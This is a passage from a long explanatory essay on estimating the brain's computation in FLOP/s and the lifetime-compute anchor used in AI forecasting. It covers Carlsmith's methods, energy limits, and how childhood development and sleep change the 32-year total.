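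These networks need far more computation than Moravec estimated. Carlsmith estimates 10^7 FLOP/s per ganglion cell for the first network and 10^8 for the second, or 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, which is mostly above the range from counting synapses.

Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a higher brain rate. The computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share a network, because most of the computation is in the first layer. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s whether it predicts one cell or 2,500. His figure of 10^7 per cell assumes 2,500, but a typical experiment covers 5 to 15, which would make the figure about 200 times higher. But these networks may be much larger than necessary, since researchers had not established how small a network could be and still predict well.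 Some image classifiers process larger, full-colour pictures with less computation than the salamander network uses.

The retina may also be unrepresentative of the rest of the brain. Its connections are sparser than the cortex's, and it probably changes less with experience. If learning takes a lot of computation, scaling up from the retina would give too low an estimate. Moravec argued that the estimate would instead be too high, because vision is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue.

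### Scaling up from the visual cortex

The visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles vision, can be compared with image classifiers, networks that name the main object in a picture. Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a classifier designed to use few operations, which needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, its top five guesses include the correct label about 95% of the time, which is roughly what a person achieves. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that pace.

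Getting from there to the whole brain takes two guesses. One is how much bigger the network would have to be to recognise objects as well as a person does outside the test. In his middle case Carlsmith multiplies by 100, about the extra cost of a 2020 network that coped better with photographs unlike those it had trained on. The other guess is how much of the visual cortex is doing this job, which he puts at 1%. The visual cortex has very roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the job occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain:

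10^10 FLOP/s × 100 = 10^12 FLOP/s

10^12 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s, and 10^12 ÷ 0.0001 = 10^16 FLOP/s

His lower and higher guesses widen the range to 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is close to the range from counting synapses, but he calls his inputs "very made-up", so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Comparing classifiers with the visual cortex has some basis, because both contain units that respond to edges, curves and colours. In 2019 Cadena and colleagues found that the features learned by a classifier accounted for 51.6% of the explainable variation in the activity of neurons in monkeys' V1, the first cortical area to process vision. A network trained directly on the neurons' activity did slightly worse, at 49.8%.

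The same experiment shows that much else goes on in V1. The picture the monkey was looking at explained more than 15% of the variation in only about half of the 307 neurons recorded. In mice, V1 activity also depends on how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. It may not make sense to ask what percentage of the visual cortex a classifier replaces, which Carlsmith compares to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

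The estimate also depends on the choice of task. A 2020 network that also located several objects in each image used about 300 times as many FLOP per image as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from that network would raise the estimate by more than two orders of magnitude, unless locating objects also takes up a larger share of the brain.

Carlsmith still takes the comparison as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 isn't much too low. An estimate well above 10^17 would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 supplies only about 0.1% of the computation needed to match 1% of V1.

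Comparisons with other tasks tend to give lower figures. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for nanotechnology, estimated that a speech recognition system needed 10^9 FLOP/s to do a job that takes up more than 0.1% of the brain. This implies at most about 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His comparison with a translation system gave 10^13 FLOP/s. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, his comparisons suggest that the brain's basic capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s. Like the estimate from vision, these estimates depend on guesses about the share of the brain devoted to each task.

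### A ceiling from the brain's energy supply

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It does not require knowing what any part of the brain is for.

The principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one. Entropy is a measure of how many microscopic states a system could be in, and halving that number lowers it by k × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory cell loses. At a temperature T, that means giving off heat of at least:

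k × T × ln 2 per bit erased

The brain runs at about 310 kelvin, or 37°C, so the minimum is:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = about 3 × 10^-21 joules

An adult brain uses at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. At 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erasure, that allows a maximum of about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Perhaps 40% of the energy goes to upkeep and other work besides signalling, but excluding that share would lower the maximum by less than a factor of two.

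Turning erasures into FLOP takes a further assumption. An ordinary FLOP combines two numbers into one, so unless the computer saves an input, it loses at least one number's worth of bits. Real chips erase many more along the way. The ceiling therefore depends on what each FLOP costs:

| Minimum cost of one FLOP | Most FLOP/s possible on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| 1 bit erased | 7 × 10^21 |
| 8 bits erased, the length of one 8-bit number | 9 × 10^20 |
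| 1 molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier | about 10^20 |
| 512 bits erased, for multiplying 8-bit numbers on an efficient digital circuit | about 10^19 |

These limits apply to a computer that performs FLOP with the brain's energy. To apply them to the computation that the brain's tasks require, Carlsmith has to assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation.

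A computer can in principle avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to work backwards from the answer to the inputs. Some hard problems, such as factoring RSA-240, require no erasure, however many FLOP the search takes, because the product and its two prime factors determine each other.

The brain seems to waste far too much energy to be computing with almost no waste heat, which supports the assumptions. A single spike in the cortex gives off 10 to 100 billion times kT, the energy scale in Landauer's formula. Computing with so little waste heat would also require extraordinarily precise hardware, but the brain is warm and noisy, with relatively large parts and signals that spread partly by diffusion. One ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules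 to do work equivalent to one FLOP, which would lower the ceiling to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Michael Frank, who works on computers designed to avoid erasing bits, did not agree. He thought some of the brain's processes might both waste almost no energy and contribute to its computation.

Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and expects 10^20 to be more than enough. But he doesn't regard the higher figure as a strict physical limit. He is most persuaded by arguments about how much energy the brain's parts waste, and those arguments would be nearly as strong without Landauer's principle.

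The ceiling is 70,000 times the top of the range from counting synapses, so it doesn't narrow that range. The 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s proposed by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is also below the ceiling of 7 × 10^21, but it would require the brain to get the equivalent of 0.5 to 5 FLOP from every ATP molecule, which is above Christiano's limit of 0.1.

### Communication between neurons

A computer also has to move information between its parts, and for some jobs this takes more time than the arithmetic. One measure of communication speed is traversed edges per second (TEPS), which comes from the supercomputer benchmark Graph500. The computer builds a large random network of points joined by edges. Starting from one point, it visits every point one edge away, then every point two edges away, and so on until it has searched the network. It does this from 64 starting points, and its score is the number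 of edges it follows per second.

A brain can't run the benchmark, but it is already a network, with neurons as the points and synapses as the links. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* counts a spike arriving at a synapse as one traversed edge:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The comparison ignores communication inside neurons and treats following a link as equivalent to sending a spike. It also assumes that differences between the two networks matter little, though each point in the benchmark has an average of 32 links and each neuron has thousands. But the brain probably has more local connections than a random network, which should make its network easier for a computer to handle.

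When *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) summarised the result, the supercomputer Sequoia held the record at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. The brain was therefore between one and about thirty times as fast as Sequoia. A cluster of 8,192 graphics chips reached 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, well inside the range for the brain, in a run that NVIDIA reported in 2025.

To convert communication into computation, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers, which performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The lower end is within Carlsmith's range, and the upper end is three times that range's maximum. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio in brains is similar.

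The ratio varies even among computers. Fugaku performs 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and scored 1.4 × 10^14 TEPS on an earlier Graph500 list, or about 2,900 FLOP/s per TEPS. Using Fugaku's ratio would raise the estimate for the brain about fivefold.

This check is also less independent than it appears, because the brain's TEPS are the spikes arriving at its synapses each second, which Carlsmith had already counted using similar figures. The method adds only a new number of FLOP per spike, 500 to 600, which comes from the design of supercomputers. Carlsmith's high figure for a spike's effect at a synapse was 100 FLOP, based on what a model would have to calculate.

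Christiano instead compared the brain with the V100 graphics chip by how much data each can move. He estimated that a spike carries about 10 bits, and that the brain sends roughly 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100 can move 10 times as much over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. If evolution was about as good at computation as at communication, relative to human engineers, the brain would perform no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

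By contrast, if each synapse stores about a byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together could perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Since comparisons with the same chip can support figures more than 1,000 times apart, the method is not very informative until someone works out which resources limit the brain. Carlsmith did not check these estimates closely, gives them little weight, and included them mainly to encourage further work.

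### A sufficient budget and a rate performed

Carlsmith sought a sufficient number of FLOP/s, and compared this to planning a bridge by studying an old one nearby. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, one can still work out how many bricks would do the same job. The question of how many bricks the steel is "equivalent" to has no clear answer until someone explains what the comparison is for.

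The number of FLOP/s a brain "performs" is unclear in the same way. Some synapses may do something close to addition, but other processes have no simple counterpart in arithmetic. The brain also runs many processes at once, on different scales. Far more ion channels open each second than spikes arrive at synapses, and there is no biological basis for choosing either as the basic operation.

Counting the brain's parts could lead to an overestimate of its computation, as it could with a V100 GPU. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its actual speed. Counting the brain's parts could also lead to an underestimate if the important computation happens inside them.

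Carlsmith's median of 10^15 FLOP/s is for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, which play roughly the same roles as in the brain. He acknowledges that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A program with a different structure might do the same tasks with less computation.

He also considers a definition closer to how we define a computer's speed: the FLOP/s needed for the hardest useful task a perfect programmer could get the brain to do. This gives the right answer for a V100, 10^14 FLOP/s. For a brain, the answer depends on what counts as programming. Teaching someone with words presumably counts, but rewiring their neurons might turn the brain into a different machine.

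Writers often drop the distinction. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, defines the brain's computational power as the number of operations an adult brain performs per unit of time. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* describes the brain as doing the "computational equivalent" of about 10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as NVIDIA's H100 chip. The lifetime calculation also drops the distinction by equating its product with the computation a brain performs by adulthood.

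The change affects what the total means. If someone wrote a program that matched the brain, including how it learns, at only 10^13 FLOP/s, the computation sufficient for 32 years would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. The number of operations a person's brain had actually performed would stay the same, because nothing about the brain would have changed.

Multiplying by time also assumes that the brain always uses its full budget, so it overestimates the total computation if the brain sometimes uses less. This is a bigger problem for the estimate from vision, which assumes that people recognise ten new images every second, than for the estimate from synapses, which uses average firing rates.

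Multiplying by 32 years also gives a total that represents an upbringing only if the program starts with roughly what a newborn has and learns from experience as efficiently as a child. A finished program that matched an adult would not need to grow up, and running it for 32 years would produce 32 years of work.

GPT-3's training total is the amount of arithmetic that chips actually carried out. The brain's lifetime figure is in the same unit, but it depends on which model of the brain is used.

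## The age cutoff and the changing rate of a growing brain

The lifetime figure also depends on how many years are counted. Cotra stops at 32, the supposed age of peak productivity, but cites no study of when people do their best work. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, which Cotra's genome anchor also uses as the longest stretch of experience a model might need before it became clear whether a change had helped.

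The brain reaches adult volume at about age six, according to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* (Benveniste, Dienel and colleagues, 2018). Using that age as the cutoff instead of 32 would give 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but a six-year-old can't do an engineer's job. The abilities a person gains between those ages come mostly from learning and from changes in how the brain is connected.

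### Cutoffs from 5 to 50

| Age cutoff | What it stands for | Seconds | FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s | Orders of magnitude from 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fluent speech | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^23 | −0.80 |
| 18 | Legal adulthood in many countries | 5.7 × 10^8 | 5.7 × 10^23 | −0.25 |
| 25 | The end of a long education | 7.9 × 10^8 | 7.9 × 10^23 | −0.10 |
| 32 | Peak productivity, as Cotra supposes | 1.0 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.00 |
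| 50 | Decades of professional experience | 1.6 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^24 | +0.20 |

The entry of −0.80 for age 5 means the total by that age is 16% of 10^24 FLOP. Raising the cutoff from age 5 to age 50 multiplies the total by ten, and each additional year adds about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The total would be 10^23 FLOP with a cutoff soon after the third birthday and 10^25 FLOP with a cutoff at age 317.

The right cutoff depends on what the trained model needs to do. If the goal is fluent language, five years might be enough. In that time, a brain performs about half the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which wrote fluently but was not transformative. By 18, most people can learn most jobs if someone teaches them, so a developer who planned to add the specialised training later might stop there. A model that had to do original science would need more, and 25 is closer to the age at which a scientist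 finishes formal training.

Peak productivity is harder to date than any of these because it probably comes at different ages in different occupations. Mathematicians may peak earlier than historians or judges. But the choice of age has little effect on the total. If the right age for transformative work were 45, the lifetime figure would be 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 0.15 orders of magnitude higher.

A late cutoff also counts some work as training. A 32-year-old engineer may have been designing bridges for ten years, and the lifetime figure includes the computation their brain did on that work. For an AI model, that computation would count as running the model rather than training it. An earlier cutoff would leave out more of this work, but also what the engineer learned on the job. Because a brain keeps learning while it works, any cutoff is partly a convention.

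Starting the count at conception instead of birth matters even less. It would probably add less than 2%, because a fetus's brain is much less active than an adult's. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* (Karbowski, 2012) includes measurements of human cortex from eight to ten weeks before birth. The frontal cortex then had about 6% of the adult density of synapses and used about a quarter as much glucose per gram as an adult's. If computation is proportional to glucose use, the months before birth add less than 1%.

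### A turning point at 32

A later study of brain scans found a biological change at the same age. In *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) concluded that the brain's large-scale wiring starts to change in a different way at around ages 9, 32, 66 and 83. They call the period from 9 to 32 adolescence.

The researchers combined nine collections of diffusion MRI scans, which measure how water moves through brain tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can trace the main bundles of fibres from the scans. The full set had 4,216 scans, and the main analysis used one scan each from 3,802 people aged 0 to 90 without neurodevelopmental conditions. They divided each brain into 90 regions and treated it as a network of regions linked by these bundles. Some brains had many more links than others, so the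 researchers kept only the strongest links in each, leaving every network with 10% of its possible links.

They then calculated 12 measures of how each network was organised. Global efficiency, for example, is high when short paths connect the regions, and modularity is high when the network splits cleanly into separate groups. Eleven of the measures changed significantly with age. A technique called UMAP reduced the 11 averages for each age to a position in three-dimensional space, and the positions across the lifespan formed a curve. The researchers looked for ages at which the curve reversed direction along one of the three dimensions.

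The result of UMAP depends on its settings, so the researchers ran it with 968 combinations of settings and chose the ages that came up most often as turning points. These were 9 (241 times), 83 (111 times), 32 (97 times) and 66 (44 times). Age 32 ranked third by this count, but it was the largest turning point when the researchers combined several measures of how much changed. Global efficiency rose and modularity fell until 32, and then both trends reversed.

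The study measured the layout of connections between brain regions, not productivity or computation, so it is at most indirect support for Cotra's choice. Earlier research had found that children with higher global efficiency tend to be more intelligent. Mousley and colleagues also note that the period from 32 to 66 coincides with a plateau in intelligence and personality, but a plateau doesn't single out 32 as the age of peak productivity. In Bradshaw (2025), *Scientists identify 4 key turning points for your brain as you age*, Mousley says that peak efficiency does not make the early thirties better than later phases, and that the finding concerns wiring, not behaviour.

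Other measures of the brain change direction or level off at different ages, so someone could also find a biological reason to set the cutoff at 20 or 37. In the same study, global efficiency was highest at 29, and the division of the network into a dense core and a sparse periphery was clearest at 20. Earlier work found that the volume of white matter, the tissue that contains most long-distance fibres, peaks at about 29, while one measure of how freely water moves through it reaches its minimum at about 36. *Waves of Maturation and Senescence* used a marker of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and treated it as relatively stable from 37 to 69.

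The turning points are also averages, and the neuroscientist Richard Betzel, who was not involved, pointed out to Bradshaw that individuals differ from the average. The researchers compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time. Where the turning points fall depends partly on how flexible a curve the researchers fit to the data, though ones near ages 10, 30 and 80 appeared with most choices.

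Even a perfect biological marker would do little to improve the estimate, because moving the cutoff from age 29 to 36 changes the total by less than 0.1 orders of magnitude. If turning points in the brain's wiring were the right guide, age 9 would also be a candidate, with a total of 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The match between the turning point at 32 and Cotra's figure is best treated as a coincidence, since Cotra rounded the number of seconds to a billion.

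In 2026 researchers published a similar chart of how the brain's activity is organised. They used 3,972 scans from 3,556 healthy people, from shortly after birth to age 100, according to UNC Health's *New functional growth chart shows how the human brain changes* (2026). Participants rested in the scanner while it recorded changes in blood oxygen, which show how different parts of the brain communicate. *Functional hierarchy of the human neocortex across the lifespan*, the paper behind the chart, describes continuous, nonlinear change from infancy into late old age. This pattern gives no obvious reason to treat one birthday as the end of development, although a continuous curve can still have turning points. The sample has relatively few scans from childhood.

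### Synapses in childhood

The assumption of a constant brain rate is doubtful, because the number of synapses changes a great deal during childhood.

Huttenlocher (1979), in *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, counted synapses in 21 normal brains from people aged newborn to 90 at death. The samples came from one layer of one part of the frontal cortex. From ages 16 to 72, the density was constant at about 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre. Newborns already had a density in the adult range, though their synapses looked immature. The density then rose to a peak at one to two years, about 50% above the adult average, and fell until age 16.

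These counts imply only a small correction to the lifetime figure. If synapse density rises linearly from the adult level at birth to 1.5 times that level, then falls linearly back to the adult level at 16, it averages 1.25 times the adult density over those years. If each synapse also handles spikes at the adult rate, the first 16 years contain as much computation as 20 adult years. This raises the 32-year total by 12.5%, or 0.05 orders of magnitude. It slightly overstates the increase, because an infant's brain is smaller and has fewer synapses at any given density.

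Other measurements give a larger surplus. Bownds (2011) reproduces the abstract of a study of dendritic spines in the prefrontal cortex of people aged from newborn to 91. Spine density in childhood was two to three times the adult level and began to fall during puberty. In the extreme case where the whole brain had three times the adult number of synapses from birth to 12, and the adult number from then on, the total for 32 years would rise by 75%, or 0.24 orders of magnitude.

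The number of spikes reaching synapses also depends on how often neurons fire, which nobody has measured across the brains of healthy children. If children had twice as many synapses as adults but their neurons fired half as often, the number of arriving spikes would be the same. Energy use can help check this because it reflects both the synapses and their activity.

### Glucose use in childhood

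The brain gets most of its energy from glucose. Chugani and colleagues (1987) measured how fast children's brains use it. They injected a radioactive form of glucose, which brain cells take up and trap, and used a PET scanner to record where it collected. Because the method exposes people to radiation, researchers rarely use it on healthy children. From more than 100 children who had been scanned, Chugani and colleagues selected 29, aged 5 days to 15 years, who had had brief neurological episodes with no significant effect on their development.

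Glucose use rose earliest in the regions that a baby needs first. In the first five weeks, glucose use was highest in the brainstem, the thalamus, part of the cerebellum and the area of cortex that handles touch and movement. By three months it had risen in much of the rest of the cortex, and by six to eight months in the frontal regions. Most grey matter reached adult rates by age two and about twice those rates by three or four. Rates stayed high until about nine and returned to adult levels in the late teens.

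Benveniste and colleagues list the averages for the cerebral hemispheres, along with those for seven adults:

| Age group | People | Glucose use, micromoles per gram per minute | Relative to adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 7 | 0.204 | 0.84 |
| 1–2 | 4 | 0.274 | 1.13 |
| 3–8 | 12 | 0.481 | 1.98 |
| 9–15 | 6 | 0.392 | 1.61 |
| 19–30 | 7 | 0.243 | 1.00 |

These rates are per gram, and an infant's brain weighs less than an adult's. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues combined the PET data with MRI measurements of brain size to estimate the whole brain's glucose use. According to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), they found that the total peaks at about age five, when the brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's.

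Kuzawa and colleagues also compared the brain's energy needs with those of the rest of the body. At birth, the brain's glucose use is equivalent to 52.5% of the body's resting energy use in boys and 59.8% in girls. The share rises to about 66% at age four, when children gain weight most slowly. They argue that human children grow slowly because their brains leave so little energy for the rest of the body.

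Many papers use this curve, but the evidence for it is thin. Kuzawa and Blair (2019), in *Is the Energy Demand of the Developing Brain Related to Lifetime Obesity Risk?*, point out that Chugani's is the only published series of PET measurements from birth to adulthood. As independent support, they note that the share of the heart's blood output that goes to the brain also peaks in early childhood. This supports the timing of the peak better than its height, because the share also depends on how much blood the rest of the body needs.

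Sources disagree about the height of the peak. *Imaging insights of FDG-PET from neonates to infants*, a review of PET scanning in young children, puts it at about 30% above the adult level. It also puts glucose use in newborns at about 30% of the adult level, much lower than Chugani's figures. Benveniste and colleagues list a study of nine children aged 3 to 11 whose brains used 24% more oxygen per gram than those of 12 young adults. If children's brains burned twice as much glucose as adults' brains, they should need about twice as much oxygen.

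### Whether glucose use tracks computation

Much of the brain's energy goes to the activity that Carlsmith's method counts. *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain*, a review, estimates that 70% of the energy from glucose supports signalling, including spikes and transmission at synapses. The brain needs more fuel when more spikes arrive at more synapses. A drop in glucose use after age nine would also fit the loss of surplus synapses.

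Karbowski tested this relationship by setting synapse counts beside glucose measurements for rats, cats, monkeys and humans. He divided glucose use by synaptic density at each age and found no statistically significant trend in the energy used per synapse. The human figures for two parts of the cortex show how closely the two quantities move together. Each number is relative to the adult value for that region:

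| Age | Frontal synapses | Frontal glucose | Temporal synapses | Temporal glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.57 | 0.48 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| 14 months | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| 3.5 years | 1.54 | 2.07 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| 12 years | 1.38 | 1.63 | 0.85 | 1.63 |
| 15 years | 1.18 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 1.50 |

In the frontal cortex, synapse density and glucose use rise and fall together, although glucose use varies more. They match much less well in the temporal cortex, where a newborn has the same synapse density as an adult but uses 38% as much glucose. The low synapse count at age 12 may be due to the small number of brains studied. With so few data points, the lack of a significant trend is weak evidence that energy per synapse stays constant, and in the temporal cortex it varies about fivefold after birth.

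Karbowski acknowledges that energy per synapse is unusually high in the human visual and temporal cortices between the ages of about 3 and 15. He suggests that some of the extra energy may support growth of the cortex, which also peaks during those years. To the extent that he is right, glucose use overstates how much more a child's brain computes than an adult's.

Goyal and colleagues had raised a similar possibility for the whole brain. They found that young children's brains use about a third more glucose than their oxygen use can account for, which suggested that the brain was using the extra glucose to build new tissue and connections. Benveniste and colleagues calculated that if all the extra glucose went into new tissue, the brain would double in size within a month. They also tested whether the brain was turning the extra glucose into lactate and releasing that into the blood. In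 65 anaesthetised children aged two to seven, they found less lactate than in adult brains and far too little to explain the gap, though the amounts were close to the limit of what the scanner could detect.

They suspect the problem is in the PET calculation. Brain cells do not handle the radioactive tracer exactly as they handle glucose, so researchers divide the tracer's rate by a correction factor to get the rate for glucose. Chugani and colleagues used 0.42, a value from early work on adults. Later studies of adults found values from 0.65 to about 0.85. Using 0.65 lowers the peak rate in Goyal's analysis from 0.58 to 0.37 micromoles per gram per minute, which is close to what children's oxygen use implies.

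For the lifetime figure, only the ratio between children's and adults' rates matters. Chugani and colleagues used the same factor at every age, so replacing 0.42 with 0.65 would lower all the rates by the same proportion and leave children at twice the adult rate. The peak would be flatter only if the correct factor is higher for children than for adults. Nobody has settled whether it is, but the oxygen measurements are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

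Glucose use may also understate brain activity in babies, because their brains burn other fuels too. Benveniste and colleagues cite measurements in infants under a year old in which ketones, which the body makes from fat, accounted for about 13% of the brain's oxygen use. Correcting for this would hardly change the total by adulthood, because the first year is such a small part of it.

A harder problem is that a child's surplus synapses may contribute little to what the child can do. Spikes at those synapses count as operations the brain performs, but a well-designed program that did the same job might not need them. However, the surplus could be part of how the brain learns, since experience helps determine which connections survive. A program that learned in the same way would then have to include it.

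### Adding up a changing rate

When the rate changes with age, the total is the integral of the rate over time. Suppose computation is proportional to glucose use, and that an adult brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Then:

Total FLOP = 10^15 FLOP/s × ∫ g(t) m(t) dt

Here g(t) is glucose use per gram of brain at age t and m(t) is brain mass at that age, both relative to adult values. The integral gives the number of seconds an adult brain would need to do the same amount of computation.

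The values of g(t) come from Chugani's averages, which have a gap between the late teens and the adult group. The calculation below fills that gap with the midpoint of the rates on either side. For m(t), it assumes that the brain averages half its adult mass in the first year, 80% from ages one to three, and 95% from three to nine.

| Age | Years | Glucose use per gram | Brain mass | Equivalent adult years |
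|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| 3 to 9 | 6 | 1.98 | 0.95 | 11.3 |
| 9 to 16 | 7 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 11.3 |
| 16 to 19 | 3 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 3.9 |
| 19 to 32 | 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13.0 |
| Total | 32 | | | 41.7 |

The first 32 years therefore contain as much computation as 41.7 years at the adult rate. This raises the lifetime figure by about 30% (0.11 orders of magnitude), from 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If we assumed a full-sized brain from birth, the increase would still be only 35%.

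The true increase is probably smaller. Chugani and colleagues found a weaker childhood peak in the cerebellum and the structures beneath the cortex, so averages for the cerebral hemispheres overstate the rise across the whole brain. Oxygen use also gives a much flatter curve. If the brain's rate per gram were 24% above the adult level from ages 3 to 12 and at the adult level otherwise, the total would be 32.9 adult years. The extra computation in childhood would almost offset the effect of the smaller brain in infancy, and the lifetime figure would rise by about 3%.

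A changing rate has more effect on when the computation happens. At a constant rate, a person reaches half the 32-year total at 16. With the rates in the table, they reach half before 14 and about two thirds by 18, so the choice between 18 and 32 as the cutoff matters slightly less than at a constant rate. These figures cover both waking and sleeping hours, although young children sleep much more than adults.

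For childhood to make the total ten times larger, the brain would have to average 19 times its adult rate from birth to 16. That is impossible if computation is proportional to energy use. At its childhood peak, the brain uses about 43% of the body's daily energy requirement, according to Kuzawa and colleagues. Even if it used the entire requirement, it would use less than five times as much energy as an adult brain. The rate could be high enough only if a child's brain did far more computation per unit of glucose than an adult's, which measurements of glucose use could not detect.

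## Whether to count sleep

A typical person spends about 12 of their first 32 years asleep. The lifetime figure includes those 12 years at the full 10^15 FLOP/s, and leaving them out lowers it by 38%.

### Waking seconds from birth to 32

Very young children sleep for about half the day. *Systematic review of the relationships between sleep duration and health indicators* cites averages from 69,542 children in 18 countries, who slept 12.8 hours a day before age two and 11.9 hours from two to five. For older ages, *Epidemiology of accelerometer-based sleep parameters in US school-aged children and adults* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2022) analysed movement data from 11,279 Americans aged six and over, who wore wrist devices day and night for a week. An algorithm used the movements to work out when each person was asleep.

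| Age | Hours asleep per day | Waking seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 12.8 | 0.29 × 10^8 |
| 2 to 6 | 11.9 | 0.64 × 10^8 |
| 6 to 14 | 9.0 | 1.58 × 10^8 |
| 14 to 18 | 8.3 | 0.83 × 10^8 |
| 18 to 26 | 8.2 | 1.66 × 10^8 |
| 26 to 32 | 8.0 | 1.26 × 10^8 |
| 0 to 32 | 9.1 on average | 6.26 × 10^8 |

The full 32 years contain 1.01 × 10^9 seconds, of which 3.84 × 10^8 are spent asleep. At 10^15 FLOP/s, counting only the waking seconds gives 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, 0.2 orders of magnitude below the usual total.

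Better data on sleep would hardly change this result. The figures from age six onwards cover only the longest sleep of each day, so they miss naps. *Sleep duration and compliance with sleep recommendations among Brazilian children and adolescents*, which pools 84 studies of 177,074 people, gives lower averages of 10.5 hours for preschoolers and 7.8 hours for adolescents. Using those values in the table lowers the overall average from 9.1 hours to 8.9.

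Someone who wanted to keep the round billion but count only waking time would have to move the age cutoff. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has 57,600 waking seconds a day:

10^9 ÷ 57,600 = 17,361 days, or 47.5 years

If we account for children's longer sleep, a person reaches a billion waking seconds just before age 50. Choosing whether to count sleep therefore affects the total about as much as moving the cutoff by 18 years.

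### Energy use and firing rates at night

Sleep alternates between two main states, REM and non-REM. REM sleep is named for its rapid eye movements. Non-REM sleep ranges from light to deep sleep, when large, slow waves of activity spread across the cortex. According to *Shorter sleep durations in adolescents reduce power density*, non-REM sleep makes up 75% to 80% of human sleep after infancy.

Researchers have measured how much glucose and oxygen the brain uses during sleep. Very low use would be a simple reason to leave sleep out. In *Cerebral Glucose Utilization During Sleep-Wake Cycle in Man*, Maquet, Dive and colleagues (1990) used PET to scan 11 young people at least three times each, a week apart, in waking, deep sleep and REM sleep. Only four scans of deep sleep and four of REM sleep were steady enough to use. The brain used 43.8% less glucose in deep sleep than in waking. It used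 4.3% more in REM sleep than in waking, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Four scans is a small sample, and other experiments found smaller drops. *Regional cerebral glucose metabolic rate in human sleep* (Buchsbaum, Gillin and colleagues, 1989) studied 36 volunteers and found that the brain used about 23% less glucose in non-REM sleep than in waking. Most of that sleep was light or moderately deep. *Cerebral Glucose Utilization During Stage 2 Sleep in Man* (Maquet, Dive and colleagues, 1992) studied 12 people and obtained six usable scans of light sleep. Glucose use was 11.5% lower on average, but it varied so much between scans that the true change could have been zero.

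*Diminished brain glucose metabolism is a significant determinant for falling rates* (Boyle, Scott and colleagues, 1994) compared the blood entering and leaving the brains of 10 people through the night, a method that doesn't need a scanner. Between 11 pm and 3 am, the brain's glucose use fell by 28% and its oxygen use by 17%. The fall depended more on how long people had been asleep than on their stage of sleep.

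Measurements of oxygen use also show that deep sleep saves much more energy than light sleep. *Cerebral oxygen metabolism and cerebral blood flow in man during light sleep* (1991) reports that oxygen use fell 25% in deep sleep and 5% in light sleep. In *Sleep-stage-dependent alterations in cerebral oxygen metabolism quantified by magnetic resonance*, Xu, Wiemken and colleagues (2024) used MRI to measure sleeping subjects' oxygen use every few seconds. In the ten of 19 subjects who reached deep sleep, oxygen use was 4% below the waking level in the lightest stage, 7% below in the next and 22% below in deep sleep.

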